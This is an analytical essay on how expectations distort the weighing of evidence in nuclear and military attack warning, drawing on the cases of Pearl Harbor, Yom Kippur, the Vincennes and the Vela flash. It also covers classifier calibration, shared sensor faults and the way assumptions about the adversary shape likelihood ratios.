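In the false missile alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, the officers who doubted the warning were right. In other crises, people with apparently good reasons for doubt missed a real attack. In another, a ship's crew who expected an attack reported things their instruments had not recorded.

An expectation can mislead analysts in two ways. With a wrong prior, they read the evidence correctly but start from a bad estimate of how likely an attack was. With a biased reading, the expectation changes what they think the evidence is, or how strongly they think it favours an attack. A biased reading counts the expectation twice, once in the prior and again in the likelihood ratio.

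Biased readings of evidence can do more damage than a wrong prior. Suppose analysts put the prior probability of an attack at one in a thousand when it should be one in ten. They then receive five independent signs of an attack, each five times more probable if an attack is coming than if it is not, so the combined likelihood ratio is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125. An analyst with a biased reading finds an innocent explanation for each sign and treats it as equally probable either way, which makes every likelihood ratio 1.

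| | Evidence read correctly | Every sign explained away |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prior, one in ten | 99.7% | 10% |
| Wrong prior, one in a thousand | 76% | 0.1% |

Even with a prior that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, analysts still reach a 76% probability of attack, which would justify almost any precaution. If they explain the signs away, their estimate stays where it began, and more evidence of the same kind won't change it. A wrong prior, once someone has written it down, is also easier to challenge than a biased reading, which looks like a fact about the evidence. Innocent explanations are often correct, but it is a mistake to assume that a sign is no more likely before an attack than at any other time just because it could have an innocent cause.

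### The silent Japanese carriers, 1941

On 26 November 1941 an American naval station reported that Japan's aircraft carriers were still near their home ports. That was the last day the Americans intercepted a radio signal they attributed to the carrier force. The force then kept radio silence until its aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December.

The Office of Naval Intelligence took the Japanese carriers' radio silence as a sign that they were in port, and on 1 December it listed them as being in home waters. Listening posts had sent reports such as "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters", by which they may have meant only that they had heard nothing. Yet in March two American commanders, Martin and Bellinger, had written that a fast Japanese raiding force might reach Hawaii without any warning from intelligence.

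Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their warning model to those ten days. They estimated how probable half a day of radio silence would have been with the carriers in different places, provided at least one American listening station was working:

| Location of the carriers | Probability of radio silence |
|---|---|
| Home waters | 0.8 |
| Open Pacific, away from likely targets | 0.8 |
| Near Oahu, the Philippines or another likely target | 0.5 |
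| Near the Chinese coast or the Mandates, Japanese-held islands in the Pacific | 0.2 |

On these figures, silence was just as probable from a fleet in mid-ocean as from one in port, so the likelihood ratio between the two was 1 and the inference that the carriers were at home was a biased reading. The silence did count against the Mandates, where the Americans expected a lot of radio traffic. Each silent half-day made the open Pacific about four times more probable relative to those islands. (Later half-days should probably count for less, since a fleet with orders to keep silent stays silent.)

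Reading the silence correctly would not have been enough, because the prior was also badly wrong. An American army list of likely Japanese objectives from July 1941 did not mention Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell used such documents to estimate a 6.2% probability that Oahu was the carriers' next target. After the breakdown of talks with Japan in late November and reports that two Japanese task forces were forming, that probability rises to 9.5%, while the probability for Manila Bay, in the Philippines, rises from 55% to 86%. On 6 December, after ten days of silence, the model still puts the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5%. Blum and Paté-Cornell say the silence carried considerable information, but that seems overstated given this result.

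The model nonetheless recommends an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the probability was even lower. This is because Blum and Paté-Cornell set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a surprise attack, so a probability of about one in 100,000 is enough to justify it. They admit there is hardly any evidence that American commanders held such values. If an alert had cost a hundredth of the loss, the threshold would have been about 1%, twice the model's 5 December estimate of the chance of an attack within four days.

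Separate reporting could have corrected the interpretation of the silence, though not the prior. An analyst who had to state how well the silence fitted each possible location would have found it hard to claim that it showed the carriers were in port. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that their model cannot identify a wrong prior. But a written prior for Oahu would have given Martin and Bellinger a figure to dispute.

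### Israel's "conception", 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israel's defence depended on calling up reservists, and the director of military intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, had promised to give enough warning for an orderly call-up. He warned of war at about 4.30 that morning, and he expected it to start at six in the evening.

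The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), mainly blamed a theory that Israelis called "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. The conception was about intent, so it belonged in the prior. The commission found that the conception had become obsolete by October 1973.

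The theory also affected how analysts read the evidence. The Egyptian and Syrian forces at the front were unprecedented in size and in how they faced Israel. Military intelligence explained the Egyptian forces as another exercise and the Syrian forces as a defensive deployment. By 5 October its analysts had begun to lose confidence in this explanation, but their summary still rated the probability of war "low" and even "lower than low". Zeira also held back from extra measures that might have revealed important information. His expectation therefore reduced both the evidence available and the weight analysts gave it.

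Some junior officers read the signs differently. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* describes a lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command who gave his superior documents on 1 and 3 October indicating that Egypt was preparing for war. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that another intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

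Analysts might have helped the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, by reporting separately that this deployment was much more probable before an attack than during an ordinary exercise, and that Egypt seemed unlikely to attack without a stronger air force. The Agranat Commission thought the data he already had justified a partial mobilisation early that week, and an extensive one on 5 October even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

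But only one body in Israel assessed intelligence for the whole government, so its analysts would have written both findings. They would probably have explained away the deployment in the first finding too. Someone who does not share the expectation has to weigh the evidence to prevent a biased reading, which is the reason for blinding forensic examiners to details of a case.

Later writers have questioned the emphasis on the conception. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends working assumptions as natural and unavoidable, provided they are flexible. That is a fair point, but the commission's complaint was that these assumptions had stopped being flexible. A second article in the magazine, *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, argues that political leaders decided wrongly because they believed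 that even the worst case could not be very bad. If so, part of the failure was in the threshold for mobilising. Leaders who underestimate the harm from a missed attack will require too high a probability of attack before they mobilise, even if the intelligence is perfect.

### An airliner that seemed to dive, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. About 290 people died. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar data, so investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the recordings with the crew's accounts. Their findings are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

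| | What the ship's system recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | Only an ordinary code of the kind airliners use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, about 12,950 feet when the ship fired | Descending, at 7,800 feet in the ship's later report |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide, about 3 miles from its centre | Apparently manoeuvring to attack |

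The first mistake was technical. About three minutes after the airliner took off, an operator reported an F-14 because his equipment had briefly shown the military code. Investigators concluded that he had left the equipment pointed at the Bandar Abbas area for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. He had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, since the airfield was also a military base.

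The crew had reason to believe him because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and American commanders had warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend. One officer did jump up and say the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain William Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it.

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although the display in front of him would have shown it climbing. The senior air-defence officer passed this report to Rogers without checking his own display. The officer later testified that he had been reacting to people he knew were reliable and that the data meant nothing to him. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

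Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a scenario unconsciously distort the data to fit it. Fogarty suggested more mundane explanations. The petty officer might have read out the range and his listeners taken it for altitude, or he might have confused the two figures on his display. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), gives another explanation. The airliner's track number had changed during the flight, and when Rogers asked about the old number, he received data on an American jet descending towards its carrier.

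The official timeline gives this some support. Two minutes before the launch, an operator on the *Vincennes* called up the old number and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. But the investigators ruled out one kind of mix-up, in which the data link between ships gives two aircraft the same number. If either mundane explanation is correct, expectation explains why nobody caught the mistake more than it explains how the mistake began.

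David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. According to Cox, he saw a gradual climb and no sign of a fighter's radar, and judged it to be an airliner. He didn't tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed that the more advanced ship had better information. The two ships are only roughly comparable, since the *Sides* was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

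Rogers and his superiors also explained away evidence that the aircraft was harmless. It emitted no fighter radar signals, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out afterwards that an attacker might use a civilian code or hide in an air corridor, but airliners do both almost all the time. If attackers used such a code half the time and airliners always did, seeing it should have halved the odds of an attack. The aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings was weak evidence of hostility. The investigators thought that the pilot, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the emergency frequency.

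Of these four cases, separate reporting had the best chance of preventing the error in this one. The large screens in front of Rogers could not display altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. A direct reading of "12,000 feet, climbing" would have contradicted them. U.S. Department of Defense investigators concluded that he might not have fired if he had used only the information from the ship's system. Crowe thought altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the matter, while General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. However, a separate report would still have included the mistaken military code as sensor evidence until somebody rechecked it.

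### A double flash over the southern oceans, 1979

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a brief, intense flash and then a longer one. On 22 September 1979 both light sensors on an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded such a double flash. It came from somewhere in an area about 3,000 miles across that included southern Africa, the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and part of Antarctica. Nobody has established beyond doubt what caused it, so it is unclear whose expectations, if anyone's, distorted the evidence.

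The case for a nuclear test began with the Vela satellites' record. All 41 earlier times a Vela satellite had detected a double flash, later data confirmed an explosion, according to the National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006). But the share of past alarms that were real depends on how often countries were testing as well as on how good the sensors were, so a flash from a region with no known testing programme deserves somewhat less confidence than the record suggests.

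The two sensors were not equally sensitive, but the ratio between their readings had been consistent in earlier explosions. This time, the ratio for the second flash did not match. American aircraft searched for radioactive debris and found none. The satellite was also more than two years past its design life.

In October three scientists reviewed the data for the CIA and found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. One of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, said he would bet two to one on it. The White House then appointed a larger panel, which included Garwin and was led by Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It started work on 1 November and soon found older signals from non-nuclear events that resembled nuclear ones in some key respects. According to *Evening Report* (1979), an official memo of 9 November, these preliminary results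 tended to raise some doubt that the flash was a nuclear explosion.

In its final report of May 1980, Ruina's panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. It cited the older signals, the sensor mismatch and the lack of persuasive corroboration. It thought a small meteoroid had more likely hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

Many government scientists disagreed. A Los Alamos analyst found "strong evidence" of an explosion, and a Sandia analyst found the signal fully consistent with a small one. Two Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) analysts calculated that the probability of a single meteoroid causing the signal was less than one in a hundred billion.

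That last figure covers only one non-nuclear cause, so it is not a likelihood ratio. The calculation should include every non-nuclear cause, including malfunctions and things nobody has thought of. SRI, the research institute whose work the DIA analysts used, had noted that other meteoroid models might produce such a signal. Ruina's panel also referred to unexplained "zoo events", whose probability is very hard to estimate.

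Politics may have influenced the panel. The main suspects were South Africa and Israel. President Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt only six months earlier, and confirming an Israeli test could have endangered it and raised the question of sanctions. Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, side with those who think the event was a test. They recount that a State Department official told Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide, that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept saying it was a test.

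This is good evidence of political pressure but weak evidence that the scientists gave in to it. Nobody knows exactly why Garwin changed his mind. Part of the disagreement also has an innocent explanation. Varona relied heavily on underwater sound recordings that the Naval Research Laboratory had only recently analysed and Ruina's panel had not fully seen.

Officials also gave the reviewers different starting points. The National Security Council asked the intelligence agencies for a study that assumed a nuclear explosion had occurred, while the White House asked Ruina's panel to look into natural causes and malfunctions. Both requests were reasonable, but someone who read only one of the reports could easily have mistaken its starting point for a finding.

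Separate reporting would have made clearer what the two sides disagreed about, though it would not have settled the dispute. In January 1980 Ruina's panel said it could not determine whether the flash was nuclear, which is a judgement about the evidence. In May its verdict was "probably not", which is a posterior and so depends on some prior view of how likely a secret test was. Opinions on that varied. The American embassy in Tel Aviv doubted press reports of an Israeli test because it thought testing would be "the height of folly" for Israel, an argument based purely on plausibility.

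Later analysis has strengthened the case for a test, which now looks the more likely explanation, though much of the official record remains classified. Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, found that all confirmed Vela detections had a similar mismatch during the second flash, although in those it began later. They also argue that most of the debris from a collision would have flown away from the sensors' field of view. They conclude the flash was consistent with a nuclear explosion seen by an ageing satellite.

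### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Signs of an attack look clearer to people who know that it happened. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur* reports that of 281 captured Egyptian officers questioned by Israeli interrogators, only 18 had known two days before the war that Egypt was about to attack. Many of the others presumably took the preparations for an exercise, as the Israelis did, despite seeing them from much closer. The deployment may therefore have been weaker evidence of an attack than it later seemed to the Agranat Commission.

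The Pearl Harbor reconstruction has a similar problem, because Blum and Paté-Cornell chose their probabilities knowing where the carriers had gone. They tried to rely on what American officers wrote at the time. The model does not simply reproduce the known outcome, since at the start of the ten days it gave a 71% chance of a carrier attack on Manila Bay by 11 December, which did not happen.

These cases are also famous because something went wrong or remained unexplained. Egypt had held similar exercises before 1973, and the analysts who called them exercises were right, but no commission investigated their success. Petrov rejected an alarm in 1983 partly because an attack with five missiles made no sense to him, and Zeira dismissed the signs of war partly because he thought Egypt wouldn't attack without a stronger air force. Their arguments were similar, and people remember Petrov as wise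 and Zeira as dogmatic largely because of how events turned out.

The four cases show that expectations can distort evidence, but not how often they do. Measuring the frequency would require a record of many judgements, including uneventful ones, in which analysts wrote down the strength of the evidence and the prior before they knew the outcome. Separate reports would create such a record. Later investigators could not tell from combined reports alone whether the assessment of the evidence or the prior had been wrong.

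## Does a detector's confidence score measure only the evidence?

An analyst who reports sensor evidence separately from the prior needs a figure for the strength of the evidence alone. The score that a detector gives an event, which engineers often call its confidence, usually also reflects a prior. Many modern detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort events into classes such as "attack" and "no attack". When a classifier outputs a probability, that probability is a posterior, and its prior is the share of attacks among the training examples.

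*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) illustrates this with a medical study. Researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease and train a classifier on their measurements. The classifier then scores every new patient as though half the population had the disease. Designers of an attack detector have a strong reason to build a similar training set, because a realistic one would contain almost no attacks.

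### Taking out the training prior

If a score is accurate for the training mix, its odds equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds in the training data. Dividing recovers the evidence:

likelihood ratio = score odds ÷ training-prior odds

A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If half the training cases were attacks, the training-prior odds are 1 and the likelihood ratio is 99. If one in ten were attacks, the training-prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 99 × 9 = 891. The table applies the same score to the two priors in the running example.

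| Share of attacks in the training data | Likelihood ratio behind a score of 0.99 | Probability of attack, calm (prior of one in a million) | Probability of attack, crisis (prior of one in a thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 99 | about 0.01% | about 9% |
| One in ten | 891 | about 0.09% | about 47% |
| One in a hundred | 9,801 | about 1% | about 91% |

The evidence in the bottom row is 99 times as strong as in the top row, but an official who sees only "0.99" cannot tell which row it came from. The odds implied by the score equal the likelihood ratio only when the training data contains equal numbers of attack and non-attack examples, and even then 0.99 is far from the probability of an attack.

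Saerens and colleagues give an equivalent formula that converts the old posterior directly into the new one. It multiplies the score for each class by the ratio of the new prior to the training prior, then rescales the results to add up to one. They tested it on a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 10% of the new cases, using the true share as the new prior raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. On a set of diabetes records, where 20% of the new cases had the disease, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 78.3%.

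They also offer a method for when nobody knows the new prior. It starts from the share in the training data, adjusts all the new scores, takes their average as a better estimate of the prior, and repeats until the estimate settles. In the 10% test, the estimate was 14.7%, close enough to bring accuracy to 93.6%. An error of that size would be far larger than a prior of one in a million. The method also needs a large batch of new cases and estimates the average across them, but an official in a crisis needs the prior for today. For attack warning, somebody has to supply the prior from outside the sensor data.

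### What calibration does and does not establish

The correction requires a calibrated score. A detector is calibrated if 99% of the events it scores at 0.99 are attacks, and likewise for every other score. *CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of calibration methods, notes that classifiers are often miscalibrated. The usual remedy is post-hoc calibration, in which engineers use labelled cases that the classifier has not trained on to fit a function that converts its scores into observed frequencies. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) recommends calibrating overconfident classifiers because errors in their scores carry over into any later adjustment of the prior.

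Calibration holds only for the mix of cases on which engineers measured it. A calibrated detector can also be useless. A detector that ignored its sensors and always reported a one-in-a-million chance of attack would be perfectly calibrated in calm times, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so its reports would provide no evidence about whether an attack was under way. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of AI models that grade other models' answers, avoids rewarding such constant guesses by relying mainly on measures that also credit a model for telling cases apart.

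Expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration, groups cases by score, finds the gap in each group between the average score and the actual share of positives, and averages the gaps. When events are rare, this average mostly reflects the ordinary cases. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) cites earlier work in which probabilities for the rare class were too low although overall calibration looked good. One remedy is to compute the error separately for the rare and common classes.

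A small error in a score near certainty can also be a large error in the odds. If a detector trained on an even split reports 0.999 when the calibrated score is 0.99, the score is less than one percentage point too high, but the odds are ten times too high. According to a derivation in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), changing the prior leaves an error in the log-odds the same size, so a tenfold error in the odds stays tenfold. In the crisis case, that error raises the estimated chance of attack from 9% to 50%.

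Researchers on rare-event detection have mostly not checked for any of this. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews a popular technique that creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones, and none of the 71 empirical studies it covers reports a calibration measure. Rebalancing the training data may also bring little benefit. The review describes a 2024 project with 1,566 prediction models on four health databases, in which randomly duplicating rare cases or discarding common ones generally did not help the models rank patients by risk, and led them to overstate the risks. Lowering the alarm threshold also catches more rare cases, without changing the probabilities.

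Rebalancing can cause large calibration errors. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested several rebalancing methods on five public data sets. In the most imbalanced one, with 70 common cases for each rare one, discarding common cases until the classes were equal raised the expected calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 cases, because a second model trained on equally few cases did just as badly. But the second model's training set was also balanced, so the error could come from too little data, a wrong prior, or both.

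### Attacks that nobody has recorded

Saerens and colleagues assume that the data in each class look the same in training and in use. In the medical example, the sick patients at a clinic must resemble the sick patients in the study, and only their share of the total may differ.

Engineers can partly check this assumption for the "no attack" class, because warning systems constantly record ordinary days. But new sources of false alarms still turn up, such as the sunlight on high clouds that probably caused a Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983. Engineers cannot check the assumption at all for the "attack" class, because they have to use simulations and test launches instead of real attacks, and a test launch rarely looks like hundreds of missiles rising at once. A likelihood ratio calculated from such a detector's score therefore measures how well the data match a simulated attack.

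Liu's experiments include a mild version of this problem. When the training data contained artificial rare cases from the interpolation technique, the standard prior correction did not significantly change the calibration error, which went from 0.090 to 0.096. Recalibrating on held-out real cases cut it to 0.026. Liu hypothesizes that interpolation changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is, so a formula that adjusts only the prior cannot correct for both changes. Simulated attacks plausibly have the same defect, and recalibrating on real attacks is not an option.

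Engineers who train vision systems for spacecraft have a similar shortage of real images. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous* (2026) describes how they generate pictures of satellites in software, which is cheap but always misses some of the more obscure lighting effects in space, so they add photographs of scale models under laboratory lamps. That may be a good compromise for docking, because engineers can learn from later missions what the simulation left out, but the first real test of an attack detector might be a nuclear war.

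Recent work on calibration under changed conditions is only moderately encouraging. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a new location. Methods designed for such changes were often no better than simple ones. Averaging several models and starting from a large pre-trained model both helped, but better calibration in the new conditions often came with worse calibration in the familiar ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe changes, post-hoc calibration could make a model's calibration worse.

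In all these tests, researchers had labelled cases from the new conditions, so they could measure how far the scores had drifted. Engineers who build attack detectors have no such cases. An opponent might also manipulate the inputs to deceive the detector, a problem that does not arise when a hospital changes scanners. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that making AI systems robust to such manipulation has proved very difficult.

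### When one fault sets off both sensors

A second sensor seems to solve the problem, because even mediocre detectors can be convincing together. The two independent detectors in the running example have a joint likelihood ratio of 9,900 × 9,900, or about 98 million, so an alarm from both means a 99% chance of attack even in calm times.

That figure depends on both detectors giving a false alarm together only once in 100 million periods. Suppose a shared fault, perhaps in a common computer, also triggers both of them once in 100,000 periods. Joint false alarms then happen about a thousand times more often. Both detectors still alarm in 98% of attacks, so the likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.00001, or about 98,000, and the posterior probability of an attack falls from 99% to about 9%.

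| How often the shared fault triggers both detectors | Likelihood ratio of a joint alarm | Probability of attack, calm | Probability of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 98 million | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 10 million periods | 8.9 million | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Once in a million periods | 970,000 | 49% | 99.9% |
| Once in 100,000 periods | 98,000 | 9% | 99% |

However good the detectors are, the likelihood ratio of a joint alarm cannot exceed one divided by the rate of the shared fault. With a fault once in 100,000 periods, the ceiling is 100,000, and more detectors with the same weakness do not raise it. Put differently, a joint alarm is more likely real than false only if attacks are more common than the faults that can imitate them. In the crisis column they are a hundred times more common, which is why the probability stays at 99% even in the bottom row. (This assumes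 that a crisis does not make the fault more frequent. Jamming, hurried software changes or tired operators could all do so.)

Agreement among more detectors can even weaken the evidence for an attack. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. Some line-ups are biased, for example because the suspect stands out, and in those line-ups witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the prior probability of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After a few identifications, each further one makes it more likely that the line-up is biased and less likely that the suspect is guilty. The effect is much weaker for accurate detectors, because an attack usually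 does set off all of them. Ten detectors with the once-in-100,000 fault would have a joint ratio of about 90,000, slightly below the 98,000 for two.

Dual phenomenology reduces the risk of errors with a shared physical cause, because whatever fools an infrared satellite will seldom also fool a radar. But signals from both sensors can later pass through the same computers, as they did at NORAD, where computers failed in 1979 and 1980. The National Academies list unrecognised assumptions and unconsidered variables among the sources of such systematic errors. AI can add others, since two classifiers trained on the same simulated attacks share the simulator's mistakes, even if one reads infrared data and the other radar. If a single model fuses the data from both sensors, as in the Chinese research that Richter and Tom describe, one error in that model can corrupt the whole verdict.

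Asking several AI models to check the same alarm would probably add less evidence than the number of models suggests, because their errors tend to be correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.59 between the errors of different small language models making rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 estimates give about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so choosing the most accurate models does not solve the problem. None of these tests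 used sensor data, and the correlation for missile tracks could be higher or lower.

### Proving that a fault is rare

Testing can seldom show that shared faults are too rare to matter. If a system runs for n periods without a fault, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 periods without a fault, which is 34 years if a period is an hour. The calm case reaches 90% only if the shared fault is as rare as one in 10 million, and showing that would take about 3,400 years.

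Even a fault rate of one in 100,000 periods may be optimistic. If each period lasts an hour, that rate means one fault about every 11 years, but NORAD's computers showed false mass attacks in both November 1979 and June 1980.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did similar arithmetic for life-critical systems such as aircraft controls. To check that the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, testers would have to run one copy of the system for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. Designers had hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two given versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours.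 But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failures, and the designers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

Butler and Finelli think it is reasonable to assume that hardware failures are independent when the parts wear out in separate boxes with separate power supplies. They reject that assumption for design mistakes, because people tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Such experiments can reveal dependent failures in fairly unreliable systems, but they cannot establish that failures are independent in very reliable ones.

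Designers can argue from theory, instead of testing, that joint false alarms are extremely rare, but the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Their assumed flaw rate is modest, since they cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do.

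The same reasoning applies to the claim that two detectors give a joint false alarm only once in 100 million periods. If that claim has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and joint false alarms happen once in a thousand periods when it is wrong, the overall rate is about one in a million, and the calm posterior drops from 99% to 49%. A long clean record would largely rule out a fault that frequent in ordinary conditions. It would be much weaker evidence against a fault that appears only in conditions in which the system has not yet operated, such as a new alignment of sun and satellite or the message traffic of a real crisis.

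According to the American warning instruction that Hayes analysed, operators can adjust the equipment to trade the rate of false reports against the chance of detection, but they can never eliminate the potential for false reports.

Engineers can, however, learn something from smaller, more frequent failures. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) describes a study of the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles that used poorly bonded tiles as a warning sign and put the risk of losing a shuttle to tile failure at about one in 1,000 per flight. A contractor later counted only tiles that had come off in flight, which had happened once in 68 flights, and lowered the estimate to one in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate returned to about one in 1,000. In a warning system, the equivalent of a poorly bonded tile might be a corrupted message or test data that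 gets onto a live line by mistake. Counting these would give a better estimate of the shared-fault rate than waiting for another false warning of a mass attack, though engineers would still have to judge how often a small fault grows into one that triggers every alarm.

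## Can the evidence be weighed without assumptions about the adversary?

Even after engineers divide out a detector's training prior and allow for the faults its sensors share, the remaining likelihood ratio depends on what kind of attack they assume, because one of its two terms is the probability of the data given an attack. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, use 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could break out. The scenarios differ in, for example, whether a state means to strike first, whether a conventional war or a crisis comes beforehand, and whether the escalation is intentional. A surprise attack on missile fields might involve hundreds of missiles, while a demonstration shot during a conventional war might involve only one.

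Statisticians call a hypothesis like "attack" composite because it covers several possibilities. A simple hypothesis gives the data one definite probability, but under a composite hypothesis the probability of the data is an average, weighted by how likely each possibility is. For "attack", those weights are judgements about the adversary.

Edwards (1966) faced this problem in an experiment for the US Air Force, reported in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*. Volunteers played analysts in a fictional 1975 and judged how much more probable each incoming report was under each of five wars than under peace. Edwards told them to ignore how likely the wars themselves were. That worked for the four specific wars, such as a Chinese attack on Japan. The fifth, "some other major conflict", took a lot of explaining, Edwards writes, because nobody can judge how probable a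 report is under it without considering which other conflicts are likely.

### Petrov's five missiles

Petrov's remark that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles is a claim about what an American attack would have looked like, so it belongs partly in the likelihood ratio. It sounds like a claim about the prior, but it doesn't address how likely the United States was to attack that night. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, Petrov's superiors had briefed him many times that an American nuclear attack would be massive, so he did not get this expectation from his instruments.

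The weight of the sensor evidence can depend heavily on that briefing. Suppose, for illustration, that when the alarm sounds, exactly five tracks appear in 0.1% of massive attacks, 50% of small attacks and 50% of false alarms. If 1% of attacks would be small, the probability of five tracks given an attack is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.6%. Dividing this by the 50% for false alarms gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.012. If 30% of attacks would be small, the ratio is about 0.30.

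In the running example, the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9,900, assuming the detector catches small attacks as reliably as massive ones. With a prior of one in a thousand, that gave odds of 9.9 to 1. The likelihood ratio for the number of tracks now multiplies those odds again.

| Share of attacks expected to be small | Likelihood ratio of five tracks | Probability of a massive attack | Probability of a small attack | Probability of any attack |
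|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 1.9% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 0.012 | 1.8% | 9% | 11% |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.3% | 75% | 75% |

Two officers could agree about the satellite, the false-alarm rate and the overall chance of an attack, and still reach probabilities of 11% and 75% because they disagree about American strategy.

The probability of a massive attack stays below 2% in every row. This matters because the main reason to respond within minutes is the fear of losing one's weapons on the ground, and five missiles could have destroyed at most a small part of the Soviet arsenal. Petrov's argument was therefore stronger as a reason not to rush than as a reason to think no missiles were coming. The exception is another kind of attack, which opens with a few missiles and continues with many, so it would look small in its first minutes. Russian officials could interpret a single rocket in 1995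 as the start of such an attack.

A low share for small attacks was probably reasonable in 1983. Warsaw Pact planners discussed limited nuclear use by NATO, but mostly with short-range weapons near the front line of a European war, which would look nothing like five missiles rising from Montana. But nobody could have chosen between 1% and 10% by counting past cases.

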